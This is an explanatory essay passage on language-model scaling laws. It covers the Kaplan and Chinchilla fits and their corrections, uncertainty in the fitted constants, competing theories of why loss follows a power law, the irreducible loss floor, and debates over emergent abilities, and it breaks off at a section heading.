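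Part of the disagreement comes from the *learning rate*, which sets how large an adjustment gradient descent makes at each step. Training usually ends with small adjustments, which lower the loss further. Kaplan and colleagues planned their runs for about 130 billion tokens and also used losses measured partway through. At 20 billion tokens, such a run is still making large adjustments, so its loss is higher than if it had been planned to end there. This overestimate is largest for short runs, which are the best use of a small compute budget. It makes the best model for a small budget look smaller than it is, so the best size appears to grow faster with compute than it does.

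How fast the best model size appears to grow with compute ($C$) also depends on which parameters are counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the *embedding parameters*, the tables that turn each token and its position into a list of numbers. Their vocabulary had 50,257 tokens, so a network two layers deep and 128 units wide has about 0.4 million parameters without the tables and 7 million with them. At 48 layers and 1,600 units, the tables add only about 6%. From the smaller network to the larger, the parameter count grows 3,750-fold without the tables and 224-fold with them. If the best amount of data grows in proportion to the full count, the best model size grows as $C^{0.5}$ by that count, but leaving out the tables makes it appear to grow as roughly $C^{0.6}$ over this range.

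Later experiments support both explanations. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) recovers a law close to Kaplan's by copying Kaplan's batch size and learning-rate schedule and leaving the network's last layer out of the count. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reproduces the disagreement in networks of only two layers by changing whether the embedding parameters count. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tests the Chinchilla analysis under various changes and concludes that its advice on dividing compute is robust.

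### The formula, with numbers

One of Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods fits a single formula to all their runs:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the *irreducible loss*, which even an ideal predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having only $N$ parameters, even with perfect training. The third is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The second and third terms make up the *reducible loss*.

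The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. They give the following losses for Gopher, for Chinchilla, and for a model with 100 times Chinchilla's compute, split evenly into ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens:

| | Parameters | Tokens | $A/N^\alpha$ | $B/D^\beta$ | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
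| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 100 times Chinchilla's compute | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

Gopher was trained on too little data. Adding parameters could not have reduced the 0.251 in the data column, so even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have had a predicted loss of 1.94, the same as Chinchilla's.

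Multiplying compute by 100 lowers the loss by only 0.12, which means the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives to the actual next token rises from 14.4% to 16.3%.

### What each halving costs

The even split in the last row is close to the best one, but the formula also gives the exact optimum. Hold $ND$ fixed, vary $N$, and set the derivative of the loss to zero:

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

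The two removable terms therefore stay in the same proportion as the budget grows. Combining this condition with $C = 6ND$ gives $N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$ and $D \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$. Putting $N$ back into its own term then shows how the whole reducible loss depends on compute:

$$L - E \;\propto\; C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

With the published constants, the exponent is $0.34 \times 0.28 / 0.62 \approx 0.154$. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes about 90 times the compute ($2^{1/0.154}$). Halving it again takes another factor of 90, or about 8,000 times the original compute in total.

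These figures depend heavily on constants that turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the runs from a scatter plot in the original paper. They used each dot's position to read the model's size and compute, and its colour to read the loss to within about 0.01. When they fitted the same formula to these points, their estimate of the irreducible loss $E$ rose to 1.82, and the exponents were about 0.348 for model size and 0.366 for data (with $A \approx 482$ and $B \approx 2085$).

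The original fit had two faults. Hoffmann and colleagues' paper rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program also stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed this second fault. Stopping too early also explains why they reported such a narrow range, 0.454 to 0.455, for one of their scaling exponents. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

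The corrected formula also removes a contradiction within the original paper. The old constants imply that Chinchilla should have been trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the paper's other two methods gave about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used. The re-fit gives about 20 as well, so the correction leaves the paper's practical advice unchanged.

With the new constants the compute exponent rises to 0.178, and halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute instead of 90. That sounds like better news for anyone hoping for lower losses, but the re-fit also has a higher floor, which leaves less loss to remove:

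| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Loss with Hoffmann's constants | Loss with the re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 10,000 | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

Cutting Chinchilla's predicted loss by 0.1 would take roughly 30 times the compute under the original constants. Under the re-fit it would take about 300 times, because 0.1 is almost two-thirds of the loss that can still be removed. Under the original constants, 100 times the compute would bring the loss down to 1.81, slightly below the re-fit's estimate of the irreducible loss.

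Two formulas whose predicted losses differ by less than 0.04 at Chinchilla's size can give tenfold different estimates of the compute needed for the next improvement. Much of the difference comes from $E$, the loss at infinite model size and infinite data. Nobody can observe $E$, so researchers have to infer it from how the measured curve bends. Besiroglu and colleagues put its standard error at 0.03, about a fifth of Chinchilla's reducible loss as calculated with their own fitted constants.

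### The scaling paradox

Scaling laws describe steeply diminishing returns, even though people often cite them as a reason to expect fast progress. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this the "scaling paradox". It looks most severe in Kaplan and colleagues' version, where the loss falls as $C^{-0.050}$, so halving it takes $2^{20}$, or about a million, times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that power laws mean "diminishing returns with increasing scale".

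Some of that severity arises because their compute law has no term for irreducible loss. Barkeshli and colleagues show that leaving it out can make an exponent look less than half as large as it is. But including the term does not support the optimistic reading either. With either set of Chinchilla constants, more than four-fifths of the total loss is irreducible, so no amount of compute could halve the total, and halving the reducible part takes 50 to 90 times the compute.

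The usual reply is that equal reductions in loss need not be equally useful, and Kaplan and colleagues give an argument for this. If a string of random tokens were added to every passage, every model's loss would rise by the same amount, because no model can predict them. Every percentage improvement would then shrink, though the models would be exactly as good as before. They suggest that the loss's distance from its floor is a more meaningful measure, and that even a small fall in it could be a large gain in quality. The hundredfold increase in the worked example halves this distance but cuts the total loss by only 6%. They also compare the loss to the size of an economy, which grows smoothly and doesn't show which inventions are behind the growth.

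This reply shows that a small fall in loss need not mean a small gain in ability. But it gives no reason to expect a large gain, because a drop of 0.1 near the floor could just as well be worth less than the same drop at a higher loss. Only tests of ability can show how abilities change as loss falls. Even if every halving of the reducible loss were as valuable as the last, each would still need 50 to 90 times the compute of the one before.

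### Where the fitted form bends or breaks

Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their own laws could not hold indefinitely. Their recipe increased data so slowly that, at some scale, their compute law would predict a lower loss than their data law allowed for that much text. They estimated that the laws would start to contradict each other at around $10^{12}$ parameters, $10^{12}$ tokens and $8.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and warned that these numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. Chinchilla used nearly that much compute two years later. Its recipe largely avoids the contradiction because it increases data as fast as model size. But Hoffmann and colleagues found that, at their highest compute budgets, the best model size grew more slowly than a power law would predict, so they thought they might still be overestimating how large the largest models should be.

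The Chinchilla formula also adds separate terms for model size and data, which is a strong assumption. It implies that doubling the data from 1.4 trillion tokens lowers the loss by 0.03 whether the model has a billion parameters or a trillion. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula for size and data, the terms interact, so the benefit of more data depends on model size.

*Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with one that combines Chinchilla's separate exponents with an interaction like Kaplan's. On one large collection of runs, the combined formula had about a third of the Chinchilla formula's error when predicting larger models and less than half when predicting longer training. When both were fitted to only a limited, L-shaped selection of those runs, the combined formula's error on the most distant predictions was about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's. In another variant of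 the fit to the full collection, however, the Chinchilla formula did better at the most distant points.

Barkeshli and colleagues find that the two-variable formula often fits much worse than the alternatives, and say it has no strong theoretical basis. They prefer to fit one curve at a time, holding either model size or data fixed and letting the constants differ from curve to curve. A power law still fits each of these curves well. When they varied the data, the best power law had 50 to 100 times less squared error than the best exponential curve, which would flatten out much sooner. They therefore dispute how the formula combines the effects of size and data, but still find that loss declines regularly. They worked mainly with small networks, so their results are weaker evidence about frontier models.

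Even with the right formula, very different constants can fit the same training runs. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the Chinchilla formula in the standard way to four published sets of runs, including one from Meta's Llama 3. They then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well, and kept the ones that gave the highest and lowest losses at 300 times the largest run's compute. The compute needed to reach the same target loss differed between these two fits by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

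Part of this spread comes from careless fitting. The standard procedure left the fitting error 2% to 180% above the lowest achievable value, and a more thorough search usually narrows the spread. But better fitting cannot eliminate it. On an artificial dataset, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two sets of constants that both had errors within 1% of the best possible but implied amounts of compute that differed by a factor of 75.

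If a developer's training compute grows fivefold each year, a factor of 14 equals about a year and a half of growth, and a factor of 146 equals about three years. The developer could correctly predict that the next model will have a lower loss and still be wrong by years about when the loss will reach a particular value.

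## Why loss follows a power law, and where the law could end

Power laws with very different constants can fit the same training runs, so more careful measurement may never settle how far the law continues. A theory of its origin could help by predicting the exponent from something other than the loss curve, or by identifying the conditions under which the law would fail. Researchers have proposed several theories. All produce a power law, so observing one is weak evidence for any particular theory, but they differ in the exponents they predict and the conditions they require.

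### Many skills of unequal frequency

One theory assumes that a learner has many separate things to learn and meets some of them far more often than others. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, reduced this to a learner that only memorises. Each example contains one item, such as a word to classify, and the learner gets it right if the same item appeared earlier. If item $i$ appears with probability $\theta_i$, the chance of an error after $n$ examples is

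$$\sum_i \theta_i(1-\theta_i)^n,$$

because the learner fails only on an item that was missing from all $n$ earlier examples.

With 1,000 equally common items, the error falls roughly as $e^{-n/1000}$, so after 10,000 examples there is almost nothing left to learn. On logarithmic axes this curve drops steeply instead of forming a straight line, as *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) illustrates. If the frequencies follow a power law, $\theta_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the error instead falls as $n^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$, because there are always rarer items the learner hasn't seen. Words in ordinary text come close to this pattern, known as Zipf's law. The most common word appears about twice as often as the second and three times as often as the third. In the book extract whose words Hutter counted, more than half of the different words appeared only once.

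The error of Hutter's learner follows a power law even though the learner never generalises, so a smooth scaling curve is not evidence that a model has learned the rules behind its data.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, applied the same idea to skills. They assume that a model either has a skill or lacks it, and that it learns the most frequently useful skills first. Take $\alpha = 0.35$, which is close to the model-size exponent in the corrected Chinchilla fit. A prediction then requires skill $k$ with probability proportional to $k^{-1.35}$. These proportions add up to about 3.46, so the top skill matters in 1/3.46, or 29%, of predictions. Suppose a missing skill adds 1 to the loss each time a prediction requires it. The reducible loss is then the total probability of all the missing skills:

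| Skills learned | A prediction requires the next skill once in | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88 | 0.363 |
| 100 | 1,800 | 0.165 |
| 1,000 | 39,000 | 0.074 |
| 10,000 | 870,000 | 0.033 |

Multiplying the number of skills by ten divides the reducible loss by about 2.2, which is $10^{0.35}$. For any $\alpha$, the probabilities of all skills after skill $n$ sum to roughly a constant times $n^{-\alpha}$.

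If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, loss falls with model size by the same exponent, $\alpha$. Data are a tighter constraint, because the training data must also contain enough examples of each skill for the model to learn it. Going from 100 skills to 1,000 takes ten times the parameters but about 22 times the data, because the 1,000th skill is about 22 times rarer than the 100th. The data exponent is therefore smaller, at $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, or 0.26 in this example.

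Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on data they had built to have this structure. The data contained 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular bits of a 100-bit string contained an odd number of ones. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, the common ones first, but the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly as a power law.

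Michaud and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in Pythia, a family of open language models. Loss fell as a power law in model size, with an exponent of 0.083, across the six smaller models (the largest did not fit), so a plot of skill frequency against rank should have a slope of about −1.08 on logarithmic axes. To find skills, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and grouped those whose loss would respond similarly to small changes in the model's parameters. In one group, the tokens continued numerical sequences. Plotting group size against rank gave a slope of −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

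That agreement means little, because slopes from −1.04 to −1.44 correspond to exponents from 0.04 to 0.44, a range that covers most of the values reported for language. The expected slope is also uncertain, because the exponent nearly doubled when Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the same six models with a term for irreducible loss.

The theory also predicts that the data exponent is always smaller than the model-size exponent, which is a sharper test. Hoffmann's published values (0.28 for data and 0.34 for model size) fit this prediction, but the corrected values (0.366 and 0.348) and Kaplan's (0.095 and 0.076) do not. One possible reason is that the theory treats parameters only as storage, while Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks also learn more efficiently.

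They think their riskiest assumption is that skills are discrete. Predictions of most individual tokens improved at several model sizes, not just one. Either those tokens depend on several skills, or learning is gradual and there are no separate skills.

Skills may also depend on one another. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes artificial data generated by several levels of nested rules. If all the rules are equally common, the learning curve is S-shaped. Progress is slow until the learner has enough examples to infer the rules, and the number of examples required grows exponentially with the number of levels. Loss therefore may not follow a power law even when the data contain plenty of structure to learn.

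### Finer resolution of a surface

A different theory treats the data as points on a surface, which a larger model can map in finer detail. Hutter explains the argument with a model that stores a function of $d$ variables at the points of an evenly spaced grid. Halving the spacing takes 4 times as many points in two dimensions and 4,096 times as many in twelve. If the function is smooth and the model draws straight pieces between the points, halving the spacing cuts the error to a quarter. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the reducible loss falls to a sixteenth. With $N$ parameters, it therefore falls as $N^{-4/d}$.

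Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan worked out this theory for neural networks in 2020, and Yasaman Bahri and colleagues extended it to the amount of data in 2021. Hutter says that Sharma and Kaplan measured $d$ as the dimension of the data in the network's second-to-last layer. They did not use the number of inputs, which would be far too large.

A model-size exponent of 0.348 implies a $d$ of about 11, while Kaplan's 0.076 implies about 53. The theory therefore needs an independent measurement of $d$. Barkeshli and colleagues doubt that it applies to language at all, because text consists of discrete tokens with no obvious surface. A defender could reply that a network turns tokens into lists of numbers, which do have a measurable dimension. That answers the objection in principle, but if the network creates the surface, the exponent depends on the network as well as the text.

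Rules also play a role in this theory, which they don't in Hutter's memorising model. Michaud and colleagues point out that if a function is a chain of simple steps, $d$ can be the largest number of inputs to any single step. Adding ten numbers is a function of ten variables, but if a network adds them two at a time, $d$ is 2 instead of 10. Finding the right steps would raise the exponent from 4/10 to 4/2.

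*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) combines the two theories in one model and recovers each as a limiting case. Which one applies depends on their exponents, because the part of the loss that falls most slowly eventually dominates. The model derives the power-law frequencies of skills from more basic assumptions. In it, networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel, so it is consistent with the gradual improvement that troubled Michaud and colleagues.

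### Predicting the exponent from text

None of this yields a number for a particular body of text before anyone has seen how loss scales on it. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, try to supply one. They propose that more training data mainly helps a model use tokens from further back:

1. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance $n$ between them, roughly as $n^{-\beta}$.
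2. A correlation estimated from $P$ tokens of text has a random error of about $1/\sqrt{P}$. The model can detect only correlations stronger than that, so it can use tokens up to a distance $n^* \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}$.
3. If a predictor sees only the last $n$ tokens, its best possible loss exceeds the ultimate floor by an amount proportional to $n^{-\gamma}$.
4. Putting the distance from step 2 into step 3 gives a reducible loss proportional to $P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$.

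They measured both decays in TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

In TinyStories, doubling the usable distance takes $2^{2\beta}$, or about 3.4, times as much text, and lowers the reducible loss by 20%.

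Cagnetta and colleagues then trained transformers modelled on GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA from scratch on different amounts of this text. They estimated the slope of the loss curve from its first few points, and repeated the estimate as they added more points. The estimates agreed with the prediction, within their margins of error, for all 8 points on WikiText and for up to 10 of the first 12 on TinyStories.

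A more demanding test used separate learning curves for predictions made from $n$ = 1, 2, 3 and more tokens of context. The curves looked very different, but rescaling the amount of data by $n^{2\beta}$ and the loss by $n^{-\gamma}$ made them fall onto a single curve. The same two constants had to align all the curves, which is much less likely to happen by luck than matching one slope.

The prediction has no adjustable constants, but Cagnetta and colleagues had to estimate $\gamma$ from the losses of trained models, because there are far too many possible passages to count directly. The values agreed across several architectures, including some that are not transformers, which suggests that they describe the text rather than the models. In WikiText the correlations change slope at a distance of about 32 tokens, and the prediction uses only the slope before that point. The training sets were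 also too small to test distances beyond a few tens of tokens. Frontier models train on trillions of tokens and can read passages of 100,000 tokens or more, and at those scales the rate of either decay could change.

Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, argues from text statistics by mathematical proof. The proof starts from Zipf's law and derives Heaps' law, under which the number of different words in a text of $t$ tokens grows as $t^b$, with $b$ below 1. If each new word brings some new information, the information in the text is a fixed amount per token plus a part that grows as $t^b$, which is Hilberg's hypothesis. The information still to be learned per extra token therefore shrinks as $t^{-(1-b)}$, and no model trained on $t$ tokens can reduce its loss faster than that.

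The step from words to information requires idealised text, in which every sentence reports one fact from an endless list and no fact helps to predict another. Each fact is a surprise the first time it appears and fully predictable afterwards, as in Hutter's memorising model. Real facts can often be predicted from other facts, so the proof leaves out much of what makes rules useful.

The theorems give only upper limits on the exponents. Earlier researchers used a compression program on corpora of up to a billion tokens and estimated $b$ at about 0.8. With that value, the exponent can be at most 0.2 for data and 0.25 for model size. Kaplan's exponents, 0.095 and 0.076, are within these limits, but the corrected Chinchilla values, 0.366 and 0.348, exceed both. This does not refute the theorems, because their limits apply only in the long run and a fit over a limited range can exceed them. But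 it suggests that either the estimate of $b$ or the idealised text is a poor match for Chinchilla's training data.

### Power laws from the learner

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether loss can follow a power law when the data don't. They generated a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, then simulated a walker who followed a random link at each step. Each point had about 13 neighbours, all equally likely to come next, and no frequency in the data followed a power law. Two-layer transformers trained to predict the walker's next position still had a loss that fell as a power law, with average exponents of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for the amount of data.

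The ideal method here is to count how often each step occurs. Its reducible loss falls in proportion to $1/D$, where $D$ is the amount of data, so halving that loss takes twice the data. The transformer's exponent is 0.75, so it needs 2.5 times the data. The exponent therefore depended at least partly on the learner.

This result shows that data without a power law can still produce power-law loss. The statistics of language may still matter, because these exponents are far larger than those for real text. Barkeshli and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers on imitations of language, the crudest generated from a table of word pairs and the better ones by small transformers with one or two layers. As the imitation improved, the model-size exponent fell from 0.98 to 0.55 and then to 0.50, while the data exponent stayed near 0.5. Even with the same kind of learner, then, loss fell more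 slowly with model size when the data was more complex.

*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) proposes a cause inside the transformer. A function called *softmax* turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing each result by their sum. Transformers use it to choose the next token, and their attention heads use it to choose which earlier tokens to read. Softmax cannot give any option a probability of exactly 1, and getting close requires a large gap between scores. With two options, the higher-scoring one gets 88% if the gap is 2, 98% if it is 4, and 99.97% if it is 8.

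Let $s$ be the spread of the scores. Once $s$ is large, most inputs have a clear winner, and nearly all the remaining loss comes from inputs on which the top two options almost tie. The share of such inputs shrinks as $1/s$, and so does the loss. Gradient descent increases $s$ in proportion to the slope of the loss, which is only about $1/s^2$:

$$\frac{ds}{d\tau} \propto \frac{1}{s^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s \propto \tau^{1/3} \quad\Rightarrow\quad L - L_0 \propto \tau^{-1/3}$$

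Here $L_0$ is the loss that further training can't remove, and $\tau$ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rate over all steps. If the model sees each example once and the learning-rate schedule keeps its shape, $\tau$ is proportional to the amount of data. Halving the reducible loss then takes eight times the data, whatever the text is about.

Liu and colleagues checked this on Pythia and on OLMo, another family of open models. The losses fell with exponents close to 1/3. The spread of the scores also grew as roughly $\tau^{1/3}$ in some attention heads, as the theory requires, but not in the softmax that chooses the next token. They trained a 160-million-parameter model to copy another model's raw scores, which bypassed that final softmax. The attention scores still spread at about the same rate, and the late part of the loss curve again had an exponent near 1/3.

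These checks covered the model's internals as well as the slope of the loss, so they are more informative than another good fit to the loss curve. They show that the attention scores and the loss change together, but not that the scores limit how fast the loss falls. Removing the bottleneck and seeing whether the exponent changes would give stronger evidence. The derivation also leaves out the randomness of training on small batches and does not cover model size.

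### Can a better method change the exponent?

The theories give very different answers about the value of more data. In the table, the last column shows how much more text it would take to halve the part of the loss that data can remove:

| Source of the exponent | Data exponent | Text needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal skills, with $\alpha = 0.348$ | 0.26 | 15 times |
| Text statistics, TinyStories | 0.185 | 42 times |
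| Text statistics, WikiText | 0.141 | About 140 times |
| Hilberg's hypothesis, with $b = 0.8$ | At most 0.2 | At least 32 times |
| Softmax | 0.333 | 8 times |
| Measured, corrected Chinchilla fit | 0.366 | 7 times |

The softmax theory comes closest to the Chinchilla measurement, but that does not establish that the theory is correct. The data exponent is supposed to be a universal constant, yet when Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the same Chinchilla runs one model size at a time, the exponents varied widely, mostly from 0.3 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.41.

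Liu and colleagues object that Cagnetta and colleagues ignored irreducible loss when analysing their data, which usually makes an exponent look too small. While Cagnetta and colleagues studied models that run short of text, Liu and colleagues studied models that run short of training time. Both run out together in a single pass through the data, so determining which one controls the loss would require experiments that vary them separately.

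This dispute matters because improvements to the exponent are worth much more than other improvements. Suppose a developer wants to cut the reducible loss to an eighth. With an exponent of 1/3, this takes 512 times the data. A method that makes every token twice as useful halves the data needed at both the starting loss and the target loss, so the multiple is still 512. Raising the exponent to 0.4 would cut the multiple to 181, and the advantage would grow with further reductions in loss.

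Cagnetta and colleagues expect a broad class of deep networks to share the exponent set by the text, so a better design in this class would shift the curve without changing its slope. This fits the finding by Hestness and colleagues that three designs for word prediction had almost the same slope. But the formula from Cagnetta and colleagues assumes that the network quickly learns to use whatever tokens are in range, and they expect shallow networks to fail at this and scale much worse. They also cite artificial hierarchical data on which convolutional networks, which apply the same operation at every position, scale better than transformers. They leave open whether some undiscovered method could scale better than transformers on language.

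Some evidence suggests that people can change the exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues found a model-size exponent of about 0.35 for small transformers with the usual settings and about 0.5 with maximal update parameterisation, a method that adjusts the initial parameters and learning rates to the width of the network. With an exponent of 0.5, halving the model-size part of the loss takes four times the parameters, instead of about seven times. They call this evidence preliminary, and the two sets of runs also differed in batch size and the amount of text available. Cagnetta and colleagues also cite Sorscher and colleagues (2022), who beat power-law scaling by carefully selecting the training data. The skills theory would predict this, because selecting data changes how often each skill appears.

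If softmax causes the slow learning, no choice of training text would help much, but a different model design might. Liu and colleagues suggest building in assumptions about which earlier tokens matter, so that attention doesn't have to concentrate as much. They also consider that any intelligent system may have to pick a few relevant things out of a huge number, in which case the slow learning may be unavoidable.

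### What sets the floor

None of these methods can push the loss below its irreducible part. In the skills theory, this part is the loss that remains on a token after the model has learned the relevant skill. The corrected Chinchilla fit estimates it at 1.82, a perplexity of about 6.2, which means that even a perfect predictor would on average be as uncertain as if it were choosing among about six equally likely tokens. The loss predicted for Chinchilla itself is 1.97, equivalent to choosing among about seven.

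The estimated floor of 1.82 depends on the text, the tokens and the fit, so it is not a constant of the English language. Barkeshli and colleagues also point out that natural language has no true probability distribution, so its entropy, the average uncertainty that would remain for a perfect predictor, has no intrinsic definition. Even for the same collection of educational web pages, their rough estimate of the floor was 3.18, while fitting the Chinchilla formula to another set of small models gave 2.80.

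The floor also depends on context length. Cagnetta and colleagues' third step implies that a predictor limited to the last $n$ tokens has a higher floor than one with a longer context. If a developer adds training data but keeps the context the same length, the loss will eventually stop following the power law and level off at the floor for that length. Lengthening the context would lower the floor and let the loss fall further.

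The law could also end with loss falling faster than before. Any corpus contains a finite number of distinct items, and Hutter shows that once a learner has seen nearly all of them, the remaining error falls exponentially. The power law lasts only while there are rarer items left to learn. In the softmax theory, loss should also fall faster once the scores approach the spread they need, because the derivation of the power law assumes they are still far from it. In Liu and colleagues' artificial models, loss could fall much faster than the one-third law predicts when the task did not require near-certain choices.

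We cannot tell from existing runs whether the loss has a true floor or a part that falls very slowly. Suppose 0.3 of the loss comes from extremely rare skills and falls with an exponent of 0.02. A thousand times more data would lower it by only 0.04, so most of it would look irreducible in a fitted curve even though a model could still learn it. The experiments behind these theories are all too small to rule this out. The largest Pythia model that Liu and colleagues examined, for example, has only 12 billion parameters.

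## How small falls in loss become new abilities

A language model can learn to add while its average loss barely changes, because few tokens in ordinary text are the answers to sums. Suppose one token in 1,000 is such an answer, and a model raises the probability it gives those tokens from 1% to 90%. Its loss on each of them falls by $\ln 90 \approx 4.5$, but its average loss falls by only 0.0045. Making every token 0.45% more likely than before would lower the average by the same amount without giving the model any new ability.

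The original Chinchilla formula predicts that using 100 times the compute will reduce loss by 0.12. That reduction could include about 27 improvements that each lower loss as much as learning to add does, or it could include no improvements of that size.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects cases in which the larger models in a family have an ability that the smaller ones don't. The paper calls such abilities *emergent*, because extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted them. In a typical case, the score stays at the level of guessing while training compute grows many times over, then rises well above that level.

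| Ability | Models | Training compute at which it appeared (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Solving more maths problems by writing out the steps | Google's LaMDA | $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Answering MMLU's exam questions | GPT-3 | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ |
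| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | Google's PaLM | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ |

GPT-3 did no better than guessing on the word-meaning task. Its developers suggested that the network design or the training objective might be to blame, but PaLM later succeeded without the suggested redesign, using about eight times GPT-3's compute. Wei and colleagues stress that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better training data can lower it.

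Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose the answer to a sum has five tokens, and the test gives a point only if all five are right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it scores $p^5$. Now take a series of models in which the loss on the answer tokens halves from each model to the next. Since $p = e^{-\text{loss}}$, the scores are:

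| Loss per answer token | Chance that a token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 2.8 | 2% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 1.6 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 0.9 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.2 | 78% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the test score is close to zero for the first two models and reaches 61% by the fifth. On a 100-question test, the first model would almost certainly score exactly zero.

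Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the answers were four or five digits long, accuracy jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to make the answer right, the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance.

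They found the same pattern in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two of its 39 preferred scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a point only if the model ranks the right option first. They also created jumps in image networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule, though they knew of no earlier reports of jumps in such networks.

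This explains how steady progress can look abrupt, but an accountant still needs every digit of a sum to be right, so a rise from 2% to 61% matters to users even if the underlying curve is smooth. Wei and colleagues had already judged the scoring explanation incomplete, because some of the jumps occur in classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get right. On six tasks, they saw the loss on the right answers improve while the scores were still near chance, but they could not predict from this when the scores would rise. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought Schaeffer and colleagues had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

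### Abilities that begin at a certain loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models' test scores with their loss instead of their size. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, using the same architecture and the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 sets of questions, and tested the three largest repeatedly during training. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they were small and had trained for a long time or large and had trained briefly.

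On eight of the question sets, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam benchmark, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of maths word problems. On these, every model scored near the level of guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and scores then rose gradually.

To see whether the scoring was responsible, Du and colleagues looked at the probability the models gave the right option in the two exam benchmarks. This also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The *Brier score*, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so that lower is better, did improve earlier. But a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers. With four options, a model that puts 70% on a random option and 10% on each of the others averages 1.02, while one that knows no more but gives every option 25%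 scores 0.75. None of the models beat 0.75 until its loss reached the threshold. This casts some doubt on another of Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, in which the jumps of Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score.

The two sets of results are compatible. All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates jumps, especially on long answers, but some abilities do seem to appear only after a model has learned much else. Du and colleagues suspect that the four question sets on which scores improved late are simply harder. The multiple-choice format cannot fully explain the delay, because scores on a reading test with a similar format improved from the start. Du and colleagues also warn that there may be no further thresholds at lower losses.

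### The abilities OpenAI found at each loss

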